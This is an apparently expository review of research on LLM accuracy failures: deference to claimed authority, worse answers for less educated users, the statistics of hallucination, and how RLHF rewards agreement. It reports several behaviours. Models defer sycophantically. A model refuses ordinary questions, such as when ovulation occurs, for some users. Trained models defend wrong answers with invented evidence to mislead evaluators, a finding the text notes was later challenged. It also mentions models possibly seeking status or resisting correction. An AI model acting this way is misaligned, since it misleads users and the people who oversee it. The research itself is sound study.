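Other researchers have used questions with known answers. Their results need a baseline, because models shift towards an answer that somebody mentions even if that person has no title. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 points when a student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by almost as much when the student mentioned the right one. Larger models moved less. (A later section deals with sycophancy and the training that rewards agreement.)

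Mammen and colleagues isolated the effect of rank by keeping the hint the same and changing only the person who gave it. They added a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B" to questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and tested 11 models with four ranks in each field. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters got 54% right without a hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student and by 36 when it came from a board-certified physician. A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38 points. The model also became more confident when the physician's hint misled it.

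The general pattern held across fields, although the gradient was much less regular in some models. Mammen and colleagues also report that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. That finding is weaker because they read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the models write out their reasoning first.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models followed answers labelled as from human experts more than answers labelled as from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that models were much more accurate when given irrelevant filler than when given a wrong answer credited to an expert, so extra text alone did not have the same effect.

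Sources labeled as reliable have the largest effects. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The models included GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, which are much newer than those in Barkett's experiments. In seven of the eight, the added sentence overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. In most of them it did more damage than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer. Neither cue made the eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, give more wrong answers. In the five models tested with several wordings, a hedged suggestion always did the least damage and a "verified" source the most.

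Models also seem to defer to sources and to users through partly separate mechanisms. Kumar and Chopra found one direction of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models showed the same pattern, but a fourth showed no clear separation. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore leave it nearly as easy to mislead as before through a search result or a retrieved document.

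### What makes a document convincing

Real documents are rarely labeled as verified, so a model has to judge them by their content and style. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues collected 2,208 paragraphs from web pages that gave conflicting answers to 238 disputed questions. They found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question. Features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference.

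This result is compatible with the strong effect of a "verified" label because the tasks differ. Wan and colleagues tested ordinary pages that argued for opposite answers, whereas the label came with a bare answer and nothing opposing it. A model can respond strongly to an explicit claim of authority and still make poor use of subtler signs that a text is trustworthy.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared how models respond to stronger and weaker evidence for the same claims. Recent or experimental evidence raised their confidence and accuracy more than older or observational evidence did, but in some cases stronger evidence gave no such benefit.

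### When deference serves the truth

These experiments often supply a wrong answer on purpose, so any deference looks like a fault. Outside the laboratory, experts are often right, and a model that ignored them would be less accurate.

Suppose a model is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions and its partner on a share b, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The partner is right and the model wrong with probability b × (1 − a), and the reverse has probability a × (1 − b). The probability that the partner is right, given a disagreement, is therefore

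b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

For a model that is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Partner's accuracy | Share of questions on which they disagree | Partner is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 63% |
| 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 39% |

If the model always defers to its partner, it ends up with the partner's accuracy, which is 10 points higher than its own in the top row and 10 points lower in the bottom row. If it defers in a random half of their disagreements, its accuracy rises or falls by 5 points instead.

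Two systems that learned from similar text may not make independent errors. Suppose the 80% partner and the 70% model are both wrong on 15% of questions, rather than the 6% expected if their errors were independent. They then disagree on only 20% of questions, and the partner is right on 75% of those. Always deferring to the partner still adds 10 points, because the gain is the difference between the two accuracies.

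A model can do better by weighing its confidence in each answer. If it has a well-founded confidence of 95% in an answer, and a partner who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the partner has only about a 17% chance of being right, so the model should keep its answer. Poor calibration makes this harder because the model's confidence is then a less reliable guide to when it should give way.

A title should matter to a model only as far as it predicts accuracy. If people called "expert" are right 80% of the time, a model that is right 70% of the time should usually defer to them. But anyone can type "expert" or "verified source" into a prompt. Suppose genuine experts are right 80% of the time and impostors 50%. Deferring to everyone who uses the title then helps the model only if more than two-thirds of them are genuine. If half are genuine, the group is right 65% of the time on average, and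 always deferring to them lowers the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to the medical result. DeepSeek-R1 gained 38 points from a physician's correct hints and lost 36 from wrong ones, so the hints would raise its overall accuracy if the physician were right more than about 48% of the time. Real physicians may well be right that often on such questions, in which case this much deference is useful. The danger is that the model responds to the title without checking whether the person has earned it.

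### Accuracy for users who seem less educated

An expert's opinion is evidence about the answer, but the asker's education usually is not. If a model gives different facts to a doctor and a mechanic who ask the same science question, it fails to track truth across audiences.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short self-introduction from an invented user before multiple-choice questions. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another, Jimmy from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked fishing and fixing old cars. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, for the less educated users than with no introduction. Accuracy fell most when the less educated user was also a non-native English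 speaker.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in dialect, hobbies and much else. The researchers therefore ran another test with introductions closely matched except for education, for users from the United States and Iran. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ, a set of 1,000 science exam questions.

| | No introduction | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
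|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

With the other details matched, GPT-4 showed no significant drop on either set of questions. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with every introduction, and did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Only Claude Opus did clearly worse for less educated users, and the drop was severe only for the Iranian user.

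Part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals, which count against accuracy. Across the main experiments, it refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when questions came with no introduction. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the question for others. Some replies were in the user's own voice, such as "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". In those cases, the model may have been playing the person described, as a base model continues a text in its writer's style, rather than deciding how much to tell him.

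Newer tests show smaller differences. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) preceded TruthfulQA questions with a plain statement of one of 18 identities, such as "high school", "PhD", "teenager" or "Muslim". Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. This is the largest gap among 18 groups, so it overstates the typical difference, and some of it may be due to chance. Across the three models in the study, factual accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender.

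The same study trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity. The probes were right 86% to 87% of the time whatever the identity, which suggests that the identity cue affected the model's choice of answer more than it affected the information available to the model. Removing irrelevant identity details before the model answered cut the average variation in TruthfulQA accuracy by 77%.

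How much answers vary with the audience also depends on the model. Banyas and Vispute (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked models the same factual questions on behalf of people from different backgrounds and measured how similar the answers were. Grok-4 was the most consistent, and several smaller models were among the least. Consistency doesn't show that a model is accurate, because similar answers can all be wrong.

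Users can also reveal their education through how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced English versions of real Chinese prompts at different levels of fluency and gave a sample of them, mostly requests for help with writing, to 34 models. Each one-point improvement in a quality such as vocabulary or spelling, rated on a four-point scale, raised the judged quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but prompts with weaker organisation and vocabulary tended to get replies that were weaker in the same ways.

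This does not prove that models give worse help to people of lower status, because a badly written request may also be harder to understand. One of the largest effects was for how fully the prompt developed its ideas. Another model judged the responses, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The study measured the quality of writing help, so it does not show whether less fluent users receive less accurate facts.

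### Seeking status

Barkett warns that models might compete for standing or resist correction that threatens it, and asks when they "pursue status". The experiments cannot answer that question because the prompts assigned every rank, and nothing a model did could change its own. A senior model that kept its rating was acting on a description that gave its judgement more weight, and may have had no tendency to protect its rank.

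A test of status-seeking would have to let a model gain or lose rank through its own choices, without telling it to seek rank. For example, the model could gain a senior role by overstating its record or refusing to admit an error, but doing so would make it perform the task less well. Researchers would also need to offer an equally easy reward that carried no rank, to check whether the model was just pursuing any reward the prompt offered. Even strong evidence that models defer to experts would not predict the result of such a test.

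## Why models write fluently about facts they have not learned

Models also give false answers when nobody has misled them, because they never learned the fact. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods. Each sounds like a real dissertation title in Kalai's field, but no model gave the right title or year.

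### Form repeats, but many facts do not

A model learns how dissertation titles sound from every such title in its training text, but it can learn the title of Kalai's dissertation only from text that mentions it. Similarly, millions of scholarly references show that surnames come first, followed by a year, a title and a journal, but only the few that cite a given paper show who wrote it and when. A model may learn the tone and order of obituaries from thousands of examples, yet encounter a particular person's date of birth once or not at all.

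*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats syntax and knowledge separately and builds on two regularities in word counts. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a collection of text grows in proportion to the collection's length raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.7. At a power of 0.5, a hundred times as much text contains only ten times as many different words, so the vocabulary soon repeats. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls steeply with its rank. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found that the frequency of 65,026 scholarly concepts falls with rank to the power 1.23, so the 1,000th most common concept appears about 290 times less often than the 10th.

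Repetition helps only if a model can represent the pattern. Trigram models, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction as it would if the sentence began with "He". If the two openings are equally common, and "her mind" follows one and "his mind" the other, that prediction will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models use the whole sentence and rarely make this mistake. But a model can't recover a birthday that the training text doesn't contain by using more context.

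### A birthday the model has never seen

A base model may have to continue "She was born on" for a person it has never read about. It has learned that a date comes next, but has no information about which one. Ignoring leap years and small seasonal differences in births, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. Its loss on the date is ln 365, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A program that draws a date from these probabilities will be wrong 364 times in 365 on average, but the sentence will be grammatical every time. The model is still perfectly calibrated, because it gives each date a 1 in 365 chance and each date is right that often.

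A loss of 5.9 on the date is large for one item, but it adds only about 0.012 to the average loss per token in a 500-token obituary. Making every actual token in the obituary about 1.2% more probable, for instance by predicting the usual phrases slightly better, would reduce the loss as much as learning the date. Pretraining rewards both improvements equally, but only the better phrasing also helps the model predict other obituaries.

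The loss also discourages abstention here. Obituary writers normally know the date, so the training text gives one. If the model moved half of its probability from dates to "I don't know", the probability of each date would halve, and the loss would rise by ln 2, from 5.9 to about 6.6. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve this. In a proof accompanying their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that abstains on an unfamiliar question exactly as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its abstention rate thus matches how often writers did not know the answer, which does not indicate whether the model has learned it.

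### From judging answers to producing them

Kalai and colleagues prove a general result that covers the birthday case. It relates two tasks: producing valid text, and judging whether a given text is valid. They call the second task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, drawn evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. In the version published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues show that

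error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the probability that the model produces an error, and |V| is the number of valid texts.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. When the judge wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. When the judge wrongly rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to low-probability texts is about right, so the probability missing from the valid ones must go to errors.

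The term |V|/|E| accounts for the small amount of probability that valid texts below the threshold can still have. It is tiny when invalid texts far outnumber valid ones. For a birthday where both the correct date and "I don't know" count as valid, the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. For a yes-or-no question it is at least 1, which makes the bound useless. A separate theorem covers multiple choice.

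The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For all texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because correcting this mismatch, like correcting overconfidence, is an easy way to lower the loss. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence, since it concerns only one threshold.

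For the unseen birthday, the bound is almost exact. If only the correct date counts as valid, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This is right for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test. With δ equal to zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

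A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives in this case, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model cannot be well calibrated to such text and also avoid errors if it cannot tell true answers from false ones. This doesn't mean that every language model must hallucinate. They point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. Post-training can sacrifice calibration, and they attribute its failure to stop the guessing largely to how developers grade models, which the next section covers.

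### What one-off facts reveal about unseen ones

To apply the bound, one needs to know how many facts a model can't judge. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), tied this to facts that appear exactly once in the training text, or singleton facts. The later work extends the result to cover prompts and abstentions. If sr is the share of the N training examples that are singletons, then with at least 99% probability

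error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts the model has seen can be used to predict its errors, through an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If one example is removed at random from the training data, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact was a singleton, meaning it appeared just once. The share of singletons is therefore close to the chance that the next fact anyone asks about will be new to the model. Because these facts follow no pattern, the right answer to a new question can be treated as if it were chosen after training ended, so nothing in training could have helped the model find it.

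Singletons thus measure how much is missing from the training data. The theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. The model that Kalai and colleagues construct reproduces every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on facts that are absent. With enough examples, its error rate is close to the lower bound. The table applies both results to birthdays, assuming 20% singletons and perfect calibration.

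| Birthday examples in training | Lower bound on the error rate | Error rate that the constructed model stays within |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The correction for sample size matters a good deal below about 100 million examples, so "at least 20%" is a rule of thumb for very large collections. The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If 80 of 100 mentions concern ten celebrities and the other 20 concern twenty people mentioned once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although those twenty people are two-thirds of everyone mentioned. The error rate likewise weights questions by how often they come up, so users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors than the bound suggests.

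The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer that nothing else helps to predict, that there is only one way to write that answer, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Real training text contains errors and many ways of stating a fact, which should raise the error rate. But real facts are often partly predictable (a person's name is a clue to their nationality and age, for example), which should lower it. The bound is uninformative for widely repeated facts such as national capitals, which models rarely get wrong.

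Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. A hallucination was a false combination, such as *Dune: Part Two* with Christopher Nolan as its director. As the share of singletons increased from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the singleton share because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem allows for.

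Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which deliberately made one model, T5-small, overconfident about them. Hallucinations in its freely written biographies fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is probably because the model wrote more often about people it had learned well, which would not help a user who asks about somebody else. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

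### How much a model can store

A low singleton rate, meaning that few facts appear exactly once in the training text, doesn't guarantee accurate recall. Most references probably appear several times, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other papers cite them. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

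Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented facts, whose information content they can calculate exactly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses artificial biographies that each contain about 47.6 bits of information apart from the name. A model's capacity is the number of bits it can recall divided by its number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

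A model with eight billion parameters has room for about 340 million of these biographies at 2 bits per parameter, or about 170 million at 1 bit. A birthday alone takes only 8.5 bits, so the model could store a great many birthdays if it used its capacity for them. But it also has to store everything else it learns, and the estimates assume far more repetition than most real facts get. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

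These figures may understate what the architecture can do. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that learned all of them. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found worse scaling because they trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. However, their models could see each fact up to 40,000 times. Their parameter count also leaves out a table with an entry for every person, place and relation, which grew with the data. The result is good evidence that width was not the limit in earlier experiments, but it has little bearing on facts a model sees once or twice.

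### A law for recalling references

Smith and colleagues measured how size and repetition combine in real models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones such as energy to narrow ones such as preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each one with online catalogues, and another model judged whether it was relevant to the topic. The quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

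For 16 models from four families, with between one billion and 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex index, which stands in for how much the training text says about it. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula gives these scores:

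| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Model size matters much more than topic frequency in this fit. A topic would need about 1,650 times as many works to match the effect of ten times as many parameters.

Size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. The fit is better within single families, at 74–94%, but each of those families contains only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation presumably reflects how developers trained the models. For example, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored 0.32, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored 0.22. Writing out reasoning first did not make up for references the models had not learned. It raised the score of the smallest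 Qwen3 model but lowered the scores of the two larger ones.

Smith and colleagues propose interference as the explanation. A model has to store far more facts than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so the directions it uses for different facts overlap. When the model recalls one fact, it also picks up faint traces of many others. If the directions are random, two facts typically overlap by about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, so the overlap is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. A larger model therefore has less noise, and a fact that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. The model recalls a fact if its signal stands out from the noise.

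If this account is right, small models should recall only the best-known papers, and the data are consistent with this. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The account gives a reason to use the formula but doesn't prove it. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic curve partly for convenience, and their data can't confirm each assumption separately.

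Models at the low end of the curve had learned what a reference looks like but almost nothing else, so they filled in the blanks with common names. Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, produced 215 references, and the service could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3, with eight billion parameters, used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

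Recall improves gradually from there. Mid-sized models often name a real paper but get the year, the journal or a co-author wrong. From the smallest Llama 3.1 to the largest, the share of references that the service could not verify fell from 42% to 13%, and the share it fully verified rose from 30% to 72%.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of the theory. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each topic appears in the training text, and a count of published works doesn't separate how often facts recur from how many facts there are. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may also arise because a broad topic gives a model more choice. It can name the ten papers it has learned best out of more than eight million works on energy, but only 32 works in the index concern school dropout in rural areas. The prompt also limited the models to the list itself, which left them little room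 to abstain. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, although the other four ran the check against human raters. In that check, the service never classified a fabricated reference as real, but it failed to recognize some real ones that contained mistakes.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the narrower topic, though the published coefficients of their formula give about 33 trillion. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both are roughly a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. Still, the formula suggests that adding parameters is an inefficient way to learn rare facts.

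### What search and retrieval change

A model can also look a fact up through retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can then find a particular person's birthday in the text and repeat it, so it does not need to have learned the date in training. This is easier because models learn common patterns best, and texts in the training data repeat earlier details far more often than they state any one rare fact.

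Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis also applies to models that search. This is true of the general bound, which holds for any system that assigns probabilities to replies, however it arrives at them. But the singleton bound assumes that the system's only information is its training examples, so retrieving documents from outside the training text can bring the error rate below that bound. Retrieving the training text itself can't, because the bound already allows for a perfect memory, but it could still help real models with facts that appeared in their training text and weren't stored reliably, such as references.

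The gain from search depends on how often it finds the right page and how often the model reads that page correctly. Suppose a model has not learned the answers to 20% of questions and guesses wrongly on all of them. If search finds the right page for 90% of these questions and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, wrong answers fall from 20% to 2.9% of all questions. Missing pages account for 2 points of the remaining 2.9, and the model could avoid those errors by abstaining whenever search finds nothing. Search can also add errors on questions the model would have got right. If search returned a wrong page for 2% of the other questions, and 60% of those pages misled the model (within the range that Kumar and Chopra found for "verified" sources in most models), wrong answers would rise by about 1 point.

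The case for retrieval is strongest for rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that models' own memory is reliable only for popular subjects and that less popular ones need retrieval. Smith and colleagues cite this finding and recommend retrieval for the rarest topics in their own study. Their results show where retrieval is most needed, but they did not test how well it works there.

A search tool also helps only when the model uses it. None of the three models that invented a title for Kalai's dissertation had searched the web. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Apparently none of the models searched for that either, and they gave three different wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Models therefore need some signal that they have not learned a fact, whether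 they respond by searching or by abstaining.

Some facts are not recorded anywhere, such as the birthday of a private person who has never published it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large models become and however well they search. A longer search won't answer such a question, so the correct response is "I don't know."

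## How training and grading reward confident and agreeable answers

Pretraining does not teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday that was not in its training data. Post-training could teach this, because developers choose which answers to reward. But human raters often cannot check a claim, and most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

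In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference alignment, raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts these choices. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

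The most common kind of reward model assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which also appears in the formula for recalling references. If raters prefer A in 55% of comparisons, A's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Developers want correct answers, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the signal they train on is two steps removed from careful expert judgement. Expert judgement costs too much to collect at scale, so developers use quicker ratings from individual people. Those ratings are still too slow for training, so developers replace the raters with a reward model, which inherits their weaknesses.

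A slight bias in the ratings can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × score), then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model either agrees with it or corrects it. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections have another. If raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β.

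| Strength of training (β) | Agreement, starting from 1% | Agreement, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 41% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 65% |
| 20 | 36% | 93% |

The same arithmetic can also favour the truth. If raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, a β of 10 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. Whether agreement rises or falls therefore depends on the raters, and the size of the change depends partly on the starting model. A model that already corrects the user almost every time changes much less unless training is very strong.

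Real scores vary among both agreeing responses and corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average. In their experiments, score gaps between agreement and correction were common, and the direction of the gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

### What raters reward

Evidence that raters respond to how correct a text looks goes back to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and a different group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

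The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked some of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in the authoritative texts. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

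Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. Complex language, another sign of expertise, was not misleading. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not change significantly with the complexity of the language, and the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex texts.

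Overall impressions also seem to affect judgements of fact. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a text that answered a different question, the raters rated it less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. A rater who dislikes a response may therefore find errors that aren't there. The models in these tests are very old, but the findings concern human raters, whose habits have probably changed less.

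### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF trains models to exploit such weaknesses. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Given the passage and the model's argument, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In one version of the experiment, the reward model learned from ratings for this task, and in another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

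Approval rose by 6 percentage points with the first reward model and by 9 with the second, while correctness barely changed. People accepted the model's wrong answers 41% of the time before training with the task-specific reward and 65% of the time afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect.

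A programming experiment gave similar results, with approval up by 14 points. Its training reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, rather than on human ratings. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the theory and the findings on raters also support this, but the best-known measurement of the effect is now weak evidence.

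### Sycophancy

Sycophancy can arise from the same process. If agreeable responses win more comparisons, training makes them more common, and a model can learn to flatter its users without aiming to please them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that such problems arose because post-training gave too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. They also note that most research linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational and does not separate the effects of the ratings, the reward model and the training method.

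*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes tests of how seven models respond when a user repeats a false claim over many turns. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which a model that starts out unsure changes most, although the study did not test the effect of each model's training.

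Some models repeatedly switched between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Such a model fails to track truth even if its average accuracy looks acceptable, because its answer depends on when the user asks. However, four of the models corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance. DeepSeek ranked as the easiest to persuade, mainly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. All seven models are at least a year and a half old, so the rankings are weak evidence about current assistants.

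### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound friendly can reduce its accuracy even without human ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models, which had between eight billion and about 70 billion parameters, on the warmer replies.

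The researchers tested the models before and after this training on medical exam questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, with an average increase of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than these averages for plain questions.

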